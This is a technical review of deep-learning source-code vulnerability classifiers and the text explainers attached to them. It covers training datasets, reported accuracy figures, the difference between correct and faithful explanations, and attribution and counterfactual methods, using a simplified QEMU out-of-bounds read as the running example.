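# Natural-language explanations for deep-learning vulnerability classifiers

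## What a vulnerability classifier reports and what it leaves out

A vulnerability classifier is a neural network that takes a piece of source code, usually a single function, and labels it vulnerable or not vulnerable. Most classifiers output only this label, so a developer still has to find out whether anything is wrong with the code and, if so, what. Since about 2023, researchers have therefore built explainers, which retrieve or write a short text about a flagged function. The text may describe the flaw in the code or what led the classifier to its label. These can differ, because a classifier may flag a flawed function for reasons unrelated to the flaw. Both kinds of explanation start from the classifier's label, which is often wrong.

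### A flaw and its catalogue entries

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to read or alter data or disable a service. The C function below contains one. It is adapted from a function in QEMU, a program that emulates whole computers, and has been simplified, with some names changed. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the original function as its running example.

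```c
int read_next_byte(Device *i2c)
{
    State *s = state_of(i2c);
    int value = s->edid_blob[s->reg];
    s->reg++;
    return value;
}
```

The array `edid_blob` has a fixed size. Each call to the function returns the byte at index `s->reg` and increments the index, but neither the code nor C itself checks that the index stays within the array. After enough calls, the function returns whatever lies next in memory, which may be data the caller should not see. The developers' patch uses the size of the array to keep the index in range.

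This flaw is numbered CVE-2019-3812 in CVE, a public catalogue in which each entry stands for one known vulnerability in one product. An entry has a short description, reviewed by human analysts, that sometimes names the affected function or file. The flaw also belongs to the category CWE-125, "out-of-bounds read", in CWE, a catalogue of kinds of weakness. A CWE entry holds a name, a general description and an example of vulnerable code, according to *VulTriage* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Other categories cover integer overflows, memory that a program frees twice, database commands built from unchecked input, and missing permission checks. Unlike a CVE entry, the text of CWE-125 applies to every out-of-bounds read, so it does not show a developer which line of this function is at fault.

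### How a classifier is built

Training takes thousands of labelled functions, far more than experts can read, so researchers take the labels from patches. For *DiverseVul* (2023), Chen, Ding and colleagues collected 7,514 commits (recorded code changes) that fixed security issues in 797 projects. When a commit changed a function, they labelled the old version vulnerable and the new version non-vulnerable. They also labelled all untouched functions in the same files non-vulnerable. The resulting dataset, also called DiverseVul, has 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 non-vulnerable functions in C and C++, from 150 CWE categories. An older dataset, Big-Vul, uses the same labelling rule and has 10,900 vulnerable functions among 188,636.

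The network has two parts. An encoder turns the function into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a small final layer turns the vector into a probability. Some encoders, such as CodeBERT and LineVul, are transformers, the architecture behind language models. They split the code into tokens (names, symbols, fragments of words) and compute a representation of each token that draws on the others. Devign and ReVeal are graph neural networks. They start from a graph of the program and update each node's vector several times with information from its neighbours. Such graphs may record the syntax, the order in which statements can run, or the way values pass from one expression to another, according to *Direction for Detection* (Ristea, McFadden and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 87 influential works.

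If z is the vector for the whole function, the final layer computes

p = σ(w·z + b),

where w and b are learned weights and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The classifier flags the function if p reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more flaws and raises more false alarms. Training adjusts the weights until p tends to come out high for functions labelled vulnerable and low for the rest. Besides the code, the network usually learns from one yes-or-no label per function and nothing more; neither the CVE description nor the reason for the patch plays any part. Which features of the code it ends up using is therefore an open question for every classifier.

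The label a classifier gives a function can depend on the random seed used in training. In *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues (2022) trained nine models three times each, changing only the seed. On average, different runs of the same model gave different labels to 34.9% of the test functions, although the overall scores barely changed.

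### How many of the flags are right

Ni, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing Look-Alike Innocent and Vulnerable Code by Subtle Semantic Representation Learning*, built a classifier called SVulD and attached an explainer that retrieves forum answers. They tested the classifier on part of Big-Vul, with 526 vulnerable functions and 9,631 others. Its recall, the share of vulnerable functions that it flagged, was 0.414, so it found about 218 and missed about 308. Its precision, the share of flags that were right, was 0.282, so it flagged roughly 770 functions in total, of which about 550, or seven in ten, were not vulnerable.

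The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low whenever either of them is low. SVulD's F1 score is 0.336. Accuracy would be misleading here because most of the functions are harmless. SVulD labelled about 91.5% of the functions correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would reach 94.8%.

SVulD was nonetheless the best of the five classifiers that Ni and colleagues compared. The flag counts in the table are approximations calculated from the published recall and precision. The last column shows the results of a further test on the patched versions of the same 526 functions.

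| Classifier | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correct flags | All flags | Patched versions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 66.0% | 11.8% | 20.0% | 347 | 2,940 | 63.1% |
| ReVeal | 35.4% | 17.2% | 23.2% | 186 | 1,080 | 43.5% |
| IVDetect | 54.0% | 14.8% | 23.1% | 284 | 1,920 | 60.3% |
| LineVul | 62.0% | 17.4% | 27.2% | 326 | 1,870 | 61.6% |
| SVulD | 41.4% | 28.2% | 33.6% | 218 | 770 | 39.4% |

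A patched function is hard to tell from the original, since just over half of the patches in Big-Vul change five lines or fewer. The four earlier classifiers wrongly flagged between 43.5% and 63.1% of the patched versions, and SVulD flagged 39.4%. These networks respond mostly to features that the patch leaves unchanged. LineVul flagged 62.0% of the vulnerable functions (its recall) and 61.6% of the same functions after repair, and ReVeal and IVDetect flagged the repaired code more often than the vulnerable code.

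SVulD flagged under 6% of the 9,631 other functions, so it does distinguish code that once held a flaw from ordinary code, perhaps because of what the code does or which project it comes from. But a classifier of this sort picks out functions that resemble vulnerable ones, and an explainer that treats the flag as correct may describe a check as missing when it is present.

### Why scores fall on PrimeVul

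Part of the problem is inaccurate labels. A commit that fixes one function often changes others, for example to rename something or pass an extra argument, and the usual rule labels all of them vulnerable. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared manual checks of "vulnerable" labels, which were correct 60% of the time in DiverseVul and 25% in Big-Vul. The samples were small, and the Big-Vul figure is based only on the Big-Vul functions in a pooled sample of 50. The researchers also found that 12.7% of the vulnerable functions in a common Big-Vul test set were exact copies of functions in the training set. Earlier researchers had split the data at random, so a model could train on a later fix and then be tested on the older flaw.

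Ding and colleagues used stricter labeling rules for their own dataset, PrimeVul. They labeled a function vulnerable only if it was the sole function the security commit changed, if the CVE description named it, or if the description named its file and the commit changed no other function in that file. Hand checks found 86% to 92% of these labels correct. They also removed duplicates, put the oldest commits in the training set and the newest in the test set, and paired vulnerable functions with their patched versions, keeping pairs that share at least 80% of their text. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 others.

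StarCoder2, a code model with seven billion parameters, reached an F1 of 68.26% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on Big-Vul, but the same trained model scored only 3.09% on PrimeVul. Training on PrimeVul instead raised that score to only 18.05%. The model trained this way labelled both functions correctly in 2.30% of pairs and labelled both harmless in 88.30%. Cleaner data explains only part of the drop. Vulnerable functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, making up under 3% of its test set against nearly 6% of Big-Vul, so the same rate of false alarms yields lower precision.

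Published scores depend so heavily on such choices that they are hard to compare. LineVul's designers reported an F1 of 91% on Big-Vul, and Steenhoek and colleagues reproduced it. Ni and colleagues removed duplicates and any function that their graph-building tool could not process, and they trained on a smaller, balanced set. In their test, LineVul scored 27.2%.

Classifiers perform even worse on new projects. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, F1 fell from 49% on projects represented in the training data to 9.4% on others. Even their best model flagged 3.5% of harmless functions (its false positive rate), which would mean hundreds of false alarms in a project with tens of thousands of functions.

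### What a reviewer needs beyond the label

When a flag is right, a reviewer still needs to know where the fault is, what causes it, what an attacker could do with it and how to repair it. In the QEMU function, the fault is in the line that reads `edid_blob`. It occurs because the code does not check `s->reg`, and an attacker could use it to leak neighbouring memory. The repair is to keep the index within the size of the array. A bare label gives none of this information, and finding it in a function of several hundred lines may take most of the reviewer's time.

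Researchers have drawn up similar lists of what a detector should report. Ristea and colleagues want it to give the vulnerability's type, the affected lines, the conditions that trigger it and the code path that leads to it, because the people who rank and repair the flaw depend on this information. Ni and colleagues point out that existing classifiers omit root cause and impact. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) say in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* that a security alert must identify the flaw's type, its location and how an attacker could exploit it. Research has mostly had a narrower aim. Of the works that Ristea and colleagues surveyed, 86% treat detection as a yes-or-no question, and the F1 scores reported on the three most popular datasets show no clear rise over the years.

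Some vulnerabilities cannot be explained from a single function. Lira and colleagues describe a flaw in libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git. One function returns a null pointer but indicates success when it receives an empty packet. A second function, in another file, uses the pointer without checking it. Neither function is clearly wrong alone, and a classifier that receives one function at a time cannot report how the two interact.

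When a classifier's flags are as unreliable as SVulD's, a reviewer also needs grounds for dismissing one. Within a minute, a developer can confirm or refute a statement that no check limits `s->reg` before the read, but not a probability of 0.83.

### Specialised classifiers and general language models

General language models such as GPT and Gemini can inspect code without special training and explain their verdicts in the same reply. Tang and colleagues used PrimeVul's paired functions to compare the trained classifiers CodeBERT, CodeT5, UniXcoder and LineVul with five methods built on GPT-4o. The GPT-4o methods labelled between 22 and 147 of 435 pairs correctly, while the trained classifiers labelled between 0 and 7, even though GPT-4o dates from 2024. One version of CodeBERT flagged every function as vulnerable. Because half of them were, it still had an F1 of 66.7%, higher than four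 of the five GPT-4o methods, which is a good reason to distrust F1 on balanced data.

The gap closes on an easier test. Trad and colleagues used 266 vulnerable functions and 260 randomly chosen harmless ones, so most of the comparison was no longer between near-identical functions. When asked directly, GPT-5.5 classified 68.1% of them correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 67.9% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 71.3%. A classifier trained on 1,000 examples of code alone also reached 67.9%. The researchers' full system, VulnLens, also gives the classifier written descriptions of the code, and it did better than all of these. Among the general models, Gemini found 95.1% of the vulnerable functions but flagged 60.0% of the harmless ones, while GPT-5.5 found only 53.8% and flagged 17.3%. GPT-5.4 labelled the QEMU function non-vulnerable.

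In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues also report false alarms, with six leading general models flagging 15% to 46% of harmless functions. The best model in their test was a specialised one from their own company, so the ranking deserves some caution. Lira and colleagues report an F1 of almost 99% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but every function in their test was vulnerable, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%.

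Prompting these models once about a single function understates what they can do. As agents that run tools, read the surrounding code and test their guesses, they now find real flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic offers such scans free to open-source projects, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*. Their raw findings still need checking. In a pilot that Wolf and Cochran (2026) describe in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the vendor Echo ran three current models on the same code and reduced 446 findings to 121 distinct potential issues, only one of which all three models had found.

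Small classifiers remain a subject of research mainly because agents are slow and expensive. Coding agents write functions faster than people can review them, and Lbath and Amini (2026), in *REVA*, want to screen each function as it appears. Their system runs a language model over the function once, without generating text, and trains a small classifier on the model's internal activity. On PrimeVul pairs, the classifier was right 60.0% of the time, taking 1.3 seconds per function and costing $1.30 per thousand functions. An agentic method using the same language model was right 59.2% of the time, but took about six minutes per function and cost $13.30 per thousand. On the same input, the language models' own yes-or-no verdicts were 7 to 9 points less accurate than the small classifier, not far above guessing. Lbath and Amini propose sending only the high-risk functions to slower agents. Their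 classifier still flagged 40% of the harmless functions, and it outputs only a risk score for each function, with no text.

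## Explaining the flaw and explaining the classifier's decision

An explanation of a flagged function may be correct, faithful, plausible or useful, and can have any one of these properties without the others. Correctness depends on the code, faithfulness on the classifier, plausibility on the reader, and usefulness on what the reader is trying to do.

An explanation is correct if it names the flaw that the code contains. If the function has no flaw, any explanation that names one is wrong. Anyone who understands the function can check this without knowing how the classifier works. An explanation can be partly correct, for example if it names the right line but the wrong cause. Ristea and colleagues cite studies in which language models put a flaw in the right category but explained it wrongly, or explained it correctly but put it in the wrong category.

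An explanation is faithful if it reports what the classifier relied on. As a rough test, a classifier relied on a variable name if renaming the variable would have changed its output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's true reasoning process, and add that researchers have no standard definition of such a process. Because every explanation simplifies, they expect none to be perfectly faithful and want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

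An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, which depends on who they are. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) notes that technical terms may persuade a layperson while an expert notices the bad reasoning behind them. An explanation is useful if it helps someone do a particular job better, such as dismissing false alarms or writing a patch. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) calls this property utility and treats it as separate from both plausibility and faithfulness.

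An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a model's input, supposedly to show which ones mattered. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users trust the better-looking highlights and so make better decisions, although the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither user performance nor human ratings can measure faithfulness. People who could recognise a faithful explanation on sight would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

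### One classifier, two functions and four texts

A classifier might flag the QEMU function because of the parameter name `i2c`, which happened to be common among vulnerable functions in its training data. The patched version contains the same name, so the classifier would flag that too, this time wrongly. The table shows two texts that an explainer might attach to each flag.

| Code | Text | Correct? | Faithful? | Plausible? | Useful to a reviewer? |
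|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (flag is right) | "No check keeps `s->reg` inside the array." | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, it points to the repair |
| Original (flag is right) | "The flag rests on the name `i2c`." | No | Yes | Perhaps not | No, the reviewer may dismiss a real flaw |
| Patched (flag is wrong) | "No check keeps `s->reg` inside the array." | No | No | Yes, until the reader finds the check | No, it wastes time |
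| Patched (flag is wrong) | "The flag rests on the name `i2c`, and the code keeps the index in range." | There is no flaw to name, but the description is accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes, the reviewer can dismiss the flag |

The sentence about the missing check is equally plausible next to either version of the function, so a reviewer has to read the code to find out whether it is true, and not every reviewer will. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people often found a language model's explanation persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

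The sentence about `i2c` is faithful for both the original function and the patched version, but it does not establish whether the code is safe. A reviewer who reads it next to the original function might reasonably decide that the flag is worthless and close a report about a real vulnerability. The same decision is right for the patched version, but the further remark that the code keeps the index in range is what justifies it. The sentence about `i2c` is valuable to the classifier's maintainers in both cases because it identifies what to fix.

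### What the explainer receives

The connection between the explainer and the classifier determines whether an explanation can be faithful by more than luck. Let x be the function being classified, f the classifier, g the explainer and t the explanation text. The label f(x) is 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "not vulnerable", and a(f, x) denotes attributions, which are scores for how much each token or line contributed to the output.

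| Arrangement | Notation | Link between text and classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Code alone | t = g(x) | None |
| Code and label | t = g(x, f(x)) | The label |
| Code, label and attributions | t = g(x, f(x), a(f, x)) | The label and the scores |
| One model gives both | (y, t) drawn from p(y, t given x) | Shared weights |
| Text comes first | t = g(x), then y = f(x, t) | The classifier reads the text |

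The label provides almost no link between the explanation and the classifier's decision. An explainer normally runs only on flagged functions, so the label f(x) is always 1 and the explanation g(x, 1) varies only with the code. The label can still affect what the explainer writes, since a language model told that a function is vulnerable may look for a flaw until it finds something to report. Many such explainers learn from human-written explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg say that this training favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

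The boundary between these arrangements is not always clear. Ni and colleagues describe SVulD's search for similar code in two ways. In one passage, they compare functions using vectors from UniXcoder, a general code model, which makes the explainer a case of g(x). In another, they use vectors from SVulD itself, so the choice of text depends partly on the classifier's internal representation.

An explainer may also receive information that looks like an attribution but doesn't come from the classifier. *X-LocVul* (Le and Huynh, 2026) examines a system in which a classifier predicts whether a function is vulnerable and which CWE category the flaw belongs to. A separate model then generates a statement likely to be at fault, and the system picks the most similar line in the code. The explainer can receive the function, this line and the category. If its explanation cites the line, it repeats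 the second model's prediction, which may be unrelated to what the classifier relied on. Even with real attributions, Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models may read too much into them, leave some out or invent causal claims when putting them into words.

Sun divides models that produce both a label y and an explanation t for an input x into those that predict first and then explain, p(y given x) × p(t given x, y), and those that explain first and then predict, p(t given x) × p(y given x, t). When the model predicts first, the explanation cannot have influenced the label and may be a justification after the fact. When it explains first, the explanation is one of the inputs to the label, but the label may still not depend on it. Using the same weights for both tasks also does not guarantee that the explanation describes how the model reached the label. Herrewijnen and colleagues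 argue that a language model has no access to the processes that generate its output, and that asking it for an explanation may change its answer.

VulnLens, the system built by Trad and colleagues, uses separate models and puts the text first. A language model describes the function seven times, each time from a different angle, such as memory access, control flow or shared state. It does not see the true label or the CWE category, and its instructions forbid words such as "vulnerable" and "safe". The classifier encodes the code as H⁽⁰⁾ and updates this representation with each description in turn, ending with H⁽⁷⁾. It then decides from

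z = pool(H⁽⁷⁾) + pool(H⁽⁰⁾),

where "pool" averages over the tokens. The descriptions can therefore influence the label, but the term pool(H⁽⁰⁾) also gives the classifier direct access to the code. For the QEMU function, one description notes that no visible check limits `s->reg`, and another notes that no lock protects the read and the update that follows it. VulnLens correctly labels the function vulnerable, but a reader cannot tell from the descriptions whether the missing check, the missing lock or something in the code itself decided the matter.

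### Two classifiers, one text

An explainer that sees only the code and the flag cannot provide evidence of why the classifier flagged the function.

1. The explainer receives the function and the fact that a classifier flagged it. Nothing else in its input, its training or its weights depends on which classifier that was.
2. Two classifiers can flag the same function while relying on different parts of it.
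3. The explainer then receives the same input for both classifiers, so it produces the same text. If it chooses its words partly at random, it draws both texts from the same probability distribution.
4. A text is evidence for one reason over another only if the text is more likely given the first reason than given the second.
5. By step 3, the text is equally likely whichever reason the classifier had. So it is not evidence about either classifier's reasons.

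Let R be a possible reason for the flag, x the code, and t the text of the explanation. Then P(R | x, flag, t) = P(R | x, flag), so someone who already has the code and the flag learns nothing about R from the text.

*UntrustVul* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two such classifiers. The function `vrrp_print_data` opens a file without checking whether the file name is a link to another file. LineVul flags the function with nearly 100% confidence, and SVulD with 94%. Tung and colleagues estimated what each classifier relied on from its attention weights, which record how strongly a transformer draws on each token. For SVulD, the line that opens the file had the largest share, 32%. For LineVul, that line had only 8%, while a line in a different branch of the code had 27%. Researchers dispute whether attention weights show what a model relies on, but these at least suggest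 that the two classifiers had different reasons. An explainer given only this function and the word "vulnerable" would write the same text for both. If the text described the unsafe file access, it would fit SVulD's apparent reason but not LineVul's, and the reader could not tell which classifier it fit.

The argument does not show that the text is unfaithful. The text may match the classifier's reason by coincidence, as it would for SVulD here. A text may also help a reader notice something in the code, and a reader who knows the classifier well might then guess its reason. But that guess would rest on the code and the reader's prior knowledge of the classifier.

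Step 2 allows classifiers that agree on one function to receive different explanations. This is compatible with the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg call the model assumption and find behind much of the research on faithfulness. The assumption concerns models that make the same predictions throughout, whereas step 2 needs agreement on only one function. LineVul and SVulD agree on `vrrp_print_data`, but LineVul flagged more than twice as many functions as SVulD in Ni and colleagues' test, so the assumption itself implies that they reason differently. The assumption is also doubtful, since two programs can give the same output for every input and compute it in different ways.

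The argument doesn't apply to explainers that violate step 1, for instance by receiving attributions or by learning from one particular classifier's behaviour. *CAuSE* (2025) presents such an explainer for classifiers that take more than one kind of input, such as images and text. Its explanations followed the classifier's predictions more closely than a comparison explainer's did, but they were less plausible, as measured by similarity to reference explanations. An explainer may therefore have to give up some plausibility to follow a classifier closely.

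Evidence about a classifier's reasons requires access to the classifier, but access alone is not enough. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss a method that turns a language model's internal state into an English description and counts the description as successful if another network can reconstruct the state from it. They object that a description may contain enough information to identify the state and still be wrong about what the state does.

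### Do developers need the classifier's reasons?

Ni and colleagues write that other researchers explain why a model made its prediction, whereas they want to explain the flaw itself and help developers understand its root cause. An explanation of the root cause may be all that developers need.

For repairs, this seems right. Le and Huynh list what an analyst still has to do after a flag: find the relevant statement, understand the unsafe behaviour, judge whether the code supports the explanation, and decide whether a proposed repair addresses the cause. None of this requires knowing what the classifier relied on. A developer who reads that no check limits `s->reg` can look at the function and act on what is there, so Herrewijnen and colleagues' claim that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation is too strong for source code. The claim is more convincing when readers cannot check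 the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

An explanation written from the code alone has the advantage that it can serve as a second opinion. If an explainer reports a missing check without being given the classifier's flag, its report adds to the evidence that the flag is right. The same report is weaker evidence if the explainer was given the flag.

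But developers also have to decide how much to trust the next flag, and for that they need to know what the classifier bases its decisions on. Someone who has read ten explanations that correctly describe missing checks may believe that the classifier detects missing checks. If it actually responds to the name `i2c`, it will be of little use in a project where that name never occurs. The people who retrain the classifier also need to know what it responds to, because they cannot remove a misleading cue they do not know about.

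A correct explanation of the flaw is also a faithful explanation of the decision if the classifier relies on the flaw, but an explanation written without access to the classifier cannot show that it does. High accuracy cannot show it either. Ristea and colleagues note that artificial examples in SARD, a collection of test programs maintained by a US government institute, have the label "bad" in their variable names. Unless researchers remove the word, a classifier could identify these examples from the names alone. Confidence is also a poor guide to whether a classifier relies on the flaw. For correct flags from four classifiers, Tung and colleagues found only weak correlations, between −0.19 and 0.11, between the classifiers' confidence and how far the lines with the highest attributions overlapped with the flawed lines.

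Pairs of vulnerable and patched functions provide better evidence. If a classifier flagged the vulnerable version and cleared the patched one in a large majority of pairs, it must be relying on something the patches changed. LineVul shows no sign of this, since it flagged patched functions about as often as vulnerable ones. Success on pairs would still leave some doubt, because many patches add an `if` statement, and a classifier could learn to look for those without considering what they check.

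The reply fails when a flag is false, however good the classifier is. The function has no flaw that the classifier could have relied on, so a description of one can neither be correct nor explain what led to the flag. Most of SVulD's flags in Ni and colleagues' test were false.

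## Highlighted code as evidence of what the classifier used

Attribution scores come from the classifier itself, so they can be evidence of why it flagged a function. Before explainers produced text, researchers used these scores to highlight code, colouring the highest-scoring tokens, lines or graph nodes. A language model can turn the highlights into sentences, but errors in the highlights may carry over into the text.

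### Scores from attention and gradients

The classifier LineVul takes its scores from attention. In each attention head of a transformer, every token divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens of the function. Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022), in *LineVul*, trained CodeBERT to classify functions and ranked the lines of each flagged function by the attention that their tokens receive. The score of token i is

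r_i = Σ_h Σ_j A_h(j, i),

where A_h(j, i) is the weight that token j gives to token i in head h of the network's first layer. The score of a line is the sum over its tokens, which favours long lines.

The network computes these weights anyway, so the ranking takes almost no extra computation. *Emerging Results in Using Explainable AI to Improve Software Vulnerability Prediction* (Al Debeyan, Hall and Madeyski, 2025) reports that LineVul placed at least one flawed line among its top ten in 65% of vulnerable functions. However, any ranking would succeed in a function of ten lines or fewer. Attention weights have no sign, so they cannot show whether a token made the network more or less likely to flag the function, and weights from the first layer don't reflect the computation in the other eleven. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (Cito, Murali and colleagues, 2021) also cites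 research in which different attention weights led to the same prediction.

Gradients measure the effect on the output more directly. The derivative of the output with respect to one input number gives the effect of a small change in that number. When a classifier is almost certain, however, small changes have hardly any effect, even on the inputs that decided the matter. The method of integrated gradients therefore starts from a neutral baseline x′, such as a row of blank tokens, and adds up the derivatives on the way to the real input x:

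r_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

Here F is the output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. The scores can be negative, and they sum to F(x) − F(x′). Each token enters the network as a vector, so its score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in that vector.

### A worked example

Suppose that a very small classifier checks for only two things. Let u be 1 if the name `i2c` occurs in the function and v be 1 if the function reads an array; otherwise they are 0. The classifier computes

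z = 3u + v − 2 and p = σ(z),

and flags the function if p is at least 0.5. The QEMU function contains both, so z is 2 and p is 0.88. For a blank baseline, z is −2. Applied to z, integrated gradients gives `i2c` a score of 3 and the array read a score of 1, which add up to the difference of 4. A tool would highlight the parameter name, although the flaw is in the line that reads `edid_blob`.

| Edit to the function | z | p | Flagged? |
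|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |
| Rename `i2c` to `bus` | −1 | 0.27 | No |
| Delete the array read | 1 | 0.73 | Yes |
| Add the missing bounds check | 2 | 0.88 | Yes |

Renaming the parameter is a counterfactual edit, a small change to the code that flips the classifier's label. Repairing the flaw does not change the label. The attribution and the counterfactual agree here because the classifier only adds up its inputs. If either of two names were enough on its own to trigger a flag, deleting one would have no effect, so a method that deletes one part at a time would score both names zero.

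### Parts that are enough and edits that change the label

IVDetect, introduced in *Vulnerability Detection with Fine-grained Interpretations* (Li, Wang and Nguyen, 2021), explains a flag by looking for a part of the function that is enough to produce it. It represents the function as a graph of statements, with links where one statement uses a value from another or runs only under its condition. After a graph neural network makes its prediction, GNNExplainer searches for a small subgraph that scores nearly the same as the whole graph. It gives each link a random initial weight, then adjusts the weights to preserve the prediction.

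Suneja, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization*, applied a similar idea to source text. Their procedure deletes pieces of a flagged function as long as the classifier still flags the rest. When they counted a correct flag only if the final snippet still contained the flaw, recall fell from the high 90s to below 60%. In the worked example, `i2c` alone gives a z of 1, so the procedure could delete the array read and keep the flag, even though the array read raised the score. If the flaw is deleted during reduction, this therefore shows that the classifier could flag the function without it, but not that the classifier ignored it.

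Cito and colleagues generated counterfactual edits for three models that check code changes at Facebook. One model predicted that a change would slow a program down. Replacing the newly added call `genHandle` with `genSimple` removed the prediction, so a developer could start by examining that call. The algorithm hides a token, uses a language model to propose replacements that fit the surrounding code, and runs the classifier on each result. If no replacement changes the label, it tries larger sets of tokens. Deleting tokens instead would often produce code unlike anything in the training data, and the label might change for that reason alone.

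Their definition also requires that the edit change the correct answer along with the classifier's answer. Replacing an unsafe call with a safe one can meet this condition, but renaming `i2c` leaves the function vulnerable, so under the definition it is closer to an adversarial example, an input designed to fool a model. The renaming is still more useful to someone who wants a faithful explanation, because it reveals the cue that the small classifier relies on. The algorithm would return the renaming anyway, because it has no access to the correct answers.

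Cito and colleagues observed that edits which make no sense to a developer often accompany wrong predictions. Three Facebook employees who saw the edits told right predictions from wrong ones in 26 of 30 cases, although the study had no comparison group that judged predictions without seeing edits. A senseless edit is only a hint that the prediction is wrong. Renaming `i2c`, for example, makes no sense as a security fix, but the classifier correctly flags the original QEMU function.

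Cao, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Coca*, combine the two kinds of search for graph-based classifiers. If G is the graph of a flagged function, they look for a small part S such that

f(S) = f(G) and f(G without S) ≠ f(G).

Coca requires the highlighted code to be enough for the classifier to flag the function, and the flag to disappear without that code. It was tested on 10,000 correctly flagged functions from the D2A dataset. With ReVeal as the classifier, 23% of the statements that GNNExplainer highlighted were relevant to the flaw, and it found 47% of the relevant statements. A purely counterfactual version, which looks only for code whose removal makes the flag disappear, was more selective, at 39% and 35% on the same two measures. Coca reached 50% and 58%. Chu, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection*, also report that counterfactual search did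 better on four graph-based classifiers than existing methods that look for code sufficient for the flag.

Cao and colleagues chose D2A for its clearly marked context, but Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) rejected it in *Beyond Fidelity* because an earlier check had found more than two-thirds of its samples wrongly labelled. The percentages are therefore rough, but the contrast between broad and selective highlights is easier to trust because it follows from what each search is designed to find.

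### How fidelity is measured

Fidelity tests an attribution by removing the code that it highlights. For N functions,

fidelity = (1/N) Σ_i [p(x_i) − p(x_i*)],

where p(x_i) is the classifier's probability that function i is vulnerable and x_i* is the same function with the k highest-scoring tokens masked. In the worked example, masking `i2c` lowers p from 0.88 to 0.27, a fidelity of 0.61. Masking the array read gives only 0.15. The highlight with the higher fidelity misses the flaw, as it should, since this classifier relies mostly on the name.

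For graphs, researchers also run the reverse test, keeping only the highlighted nodes and checking whether the output stays about the same. Cheng and colleagues found this test too easy, because even randomly chosen nodes scored well.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out another weakness of masking in *Robin*. Masked code may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so a drop in the output may reflect this unfamiliarity rather than the importance of the missing part. They trained substitute networks on code with parts missing and used those to judge the highlights. Their highlights had 67% higher fidelity than those of three earlier explainers when measured on the substitutes, but only 6% higher on the original classifier, which is the one the highlights are meant to explain.

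### Fidelity compared with coverage of the flaw

Cheng and colleagues asked whether highlights with high fidelity also mark the flaw. They tested ten explainers on seven classifiers of an older generation, none of them a transformer. Five explainers worked on four graph-based classifiers and the other five on three classifiers that read code as a sequence of tokens. All the test code came from SARD or Big-Vul and contained a flaw that the classifier had correctly flagged. If S is the set of highlighted tokens or nodes and V is the set in the flawed lines, then

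coverage = |S ∩ V| / |V|.

"Flawed lines" can mean either the triggering lines, where the error happens, or the fixing lines, which the patch changes. For example, one SARD program creates an array of 50 characters and later copies 99 characters from it into a larger array, reading past the end of the first. The copy is the triggering line, and the fixing lines come earlier, where the patch enlarges the first array. Cheng and colleagues measured coverage of each kind, using only SARD for triggering lines because Big-Vul does not mark them.

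In many cases, explainers with high fidelity had poor coverage. LIME, for example, fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on random variants of the code. On SARD, masking the seven tokens LIME scored highest lowered the output of the classifier SySeVR by 0.86 on average, compared with 0.13 for seven random tokens. But those seven tokens covered only 21% of the tokens in the fixing lines, compared with 15% for random tokens and 86% for the best possible choice. Among the graph-based explainers, DeepLift had the highest fidelity on ReVeal but covered fewer triggering lines than random highlights.

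To test how much the classifiers were responsible, Cheng and colleagues retrained three of them on balanced SARD data, in which each vulnerable function had a patched version of the same length. The table shows ReVeal's results for the seven highest-scoring nodes before and after retraining. ReVeal's accuracy hardly changed.

| Explainer | Fidelity | Coverage of triggering lines | Coverage of fixing lines |
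|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.45 → 0.21 | 61% → 40% | 40% → 68% |
| DeepLift | 0.74 → 0.51 | 75% → 41% | 73% → 80% |
| GNN-LRP | 0.53 → 0.28 | 64% → 62% | 73% → 80% |
| GNNExplainer | 0.31 → 0.14 | 56% → 54% | 57% → 56% |
| PGExplainer | 0.42 → 0.11 | 73% → 17% | 65% → 50% |

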